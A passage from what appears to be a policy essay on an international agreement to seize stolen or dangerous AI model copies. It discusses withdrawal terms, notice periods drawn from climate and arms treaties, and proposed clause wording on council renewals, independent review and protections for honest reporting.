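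That reason does not apply to theft, since members of a seizure agreement may build whatever they like. The danger is that a member leaves to steal, or steals and then leaves to escape the consequences. MIRI's twelve-month notice period is a better model. A government that gave a year's notice would alert every laboratory to strengthen its defences, and it might change its mind or lose office before the year was over. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's terms delayed the exit until November 2020, and his successor brought the country back 107 days later.

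Many arms treaties let a member leave only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Each government judges for itself whether it meets this condition, and the others may disagree. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not accept it. A seizure agreement could avoid such disputes by letting members leave without giving a reason. In place of that requirement, it could borrow a rule from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, under which a state in an armed conflict when its notice period ends remains bound until the conflict is over.

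The following wording covers these points and the safeguards above.

> Action against a copy ends after 30 days unless a majority of the council renews it, and action against a state ends after 90 days unless two thirds do. Within 60 days of each declaration, reviewers who took no part in it publish their findings. Members rehearse the procedure every year. Nobody may penalise a developer or an individual for an honest report, or use the report as evidence against them. The council reviews the list of dangerous abilities and the computation threshold every year, and the whole agreement every three years. Existing rules apply until the council replaces them. A member may leave with twelve months' notice, but not while measures against it are in force, and it remains responsible for any seizure it committed before leaving.

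The rule that *existing rules apply* prevents a member from making the clause ineffective by blocking every new list. Because a state cannot leave *while measures against it are in force*, a hostile majority might keep renewing the measures to hold it in. But renewal requires a two-thirds vote of the council every 90 days, and the state can end the measures by deleting its copies and admitting inspectors. An innocent state has no copies to delete, so it would have to persuade the reviewers instead. If they cleared it, the measures should end at once, regardless of how the council had voted.
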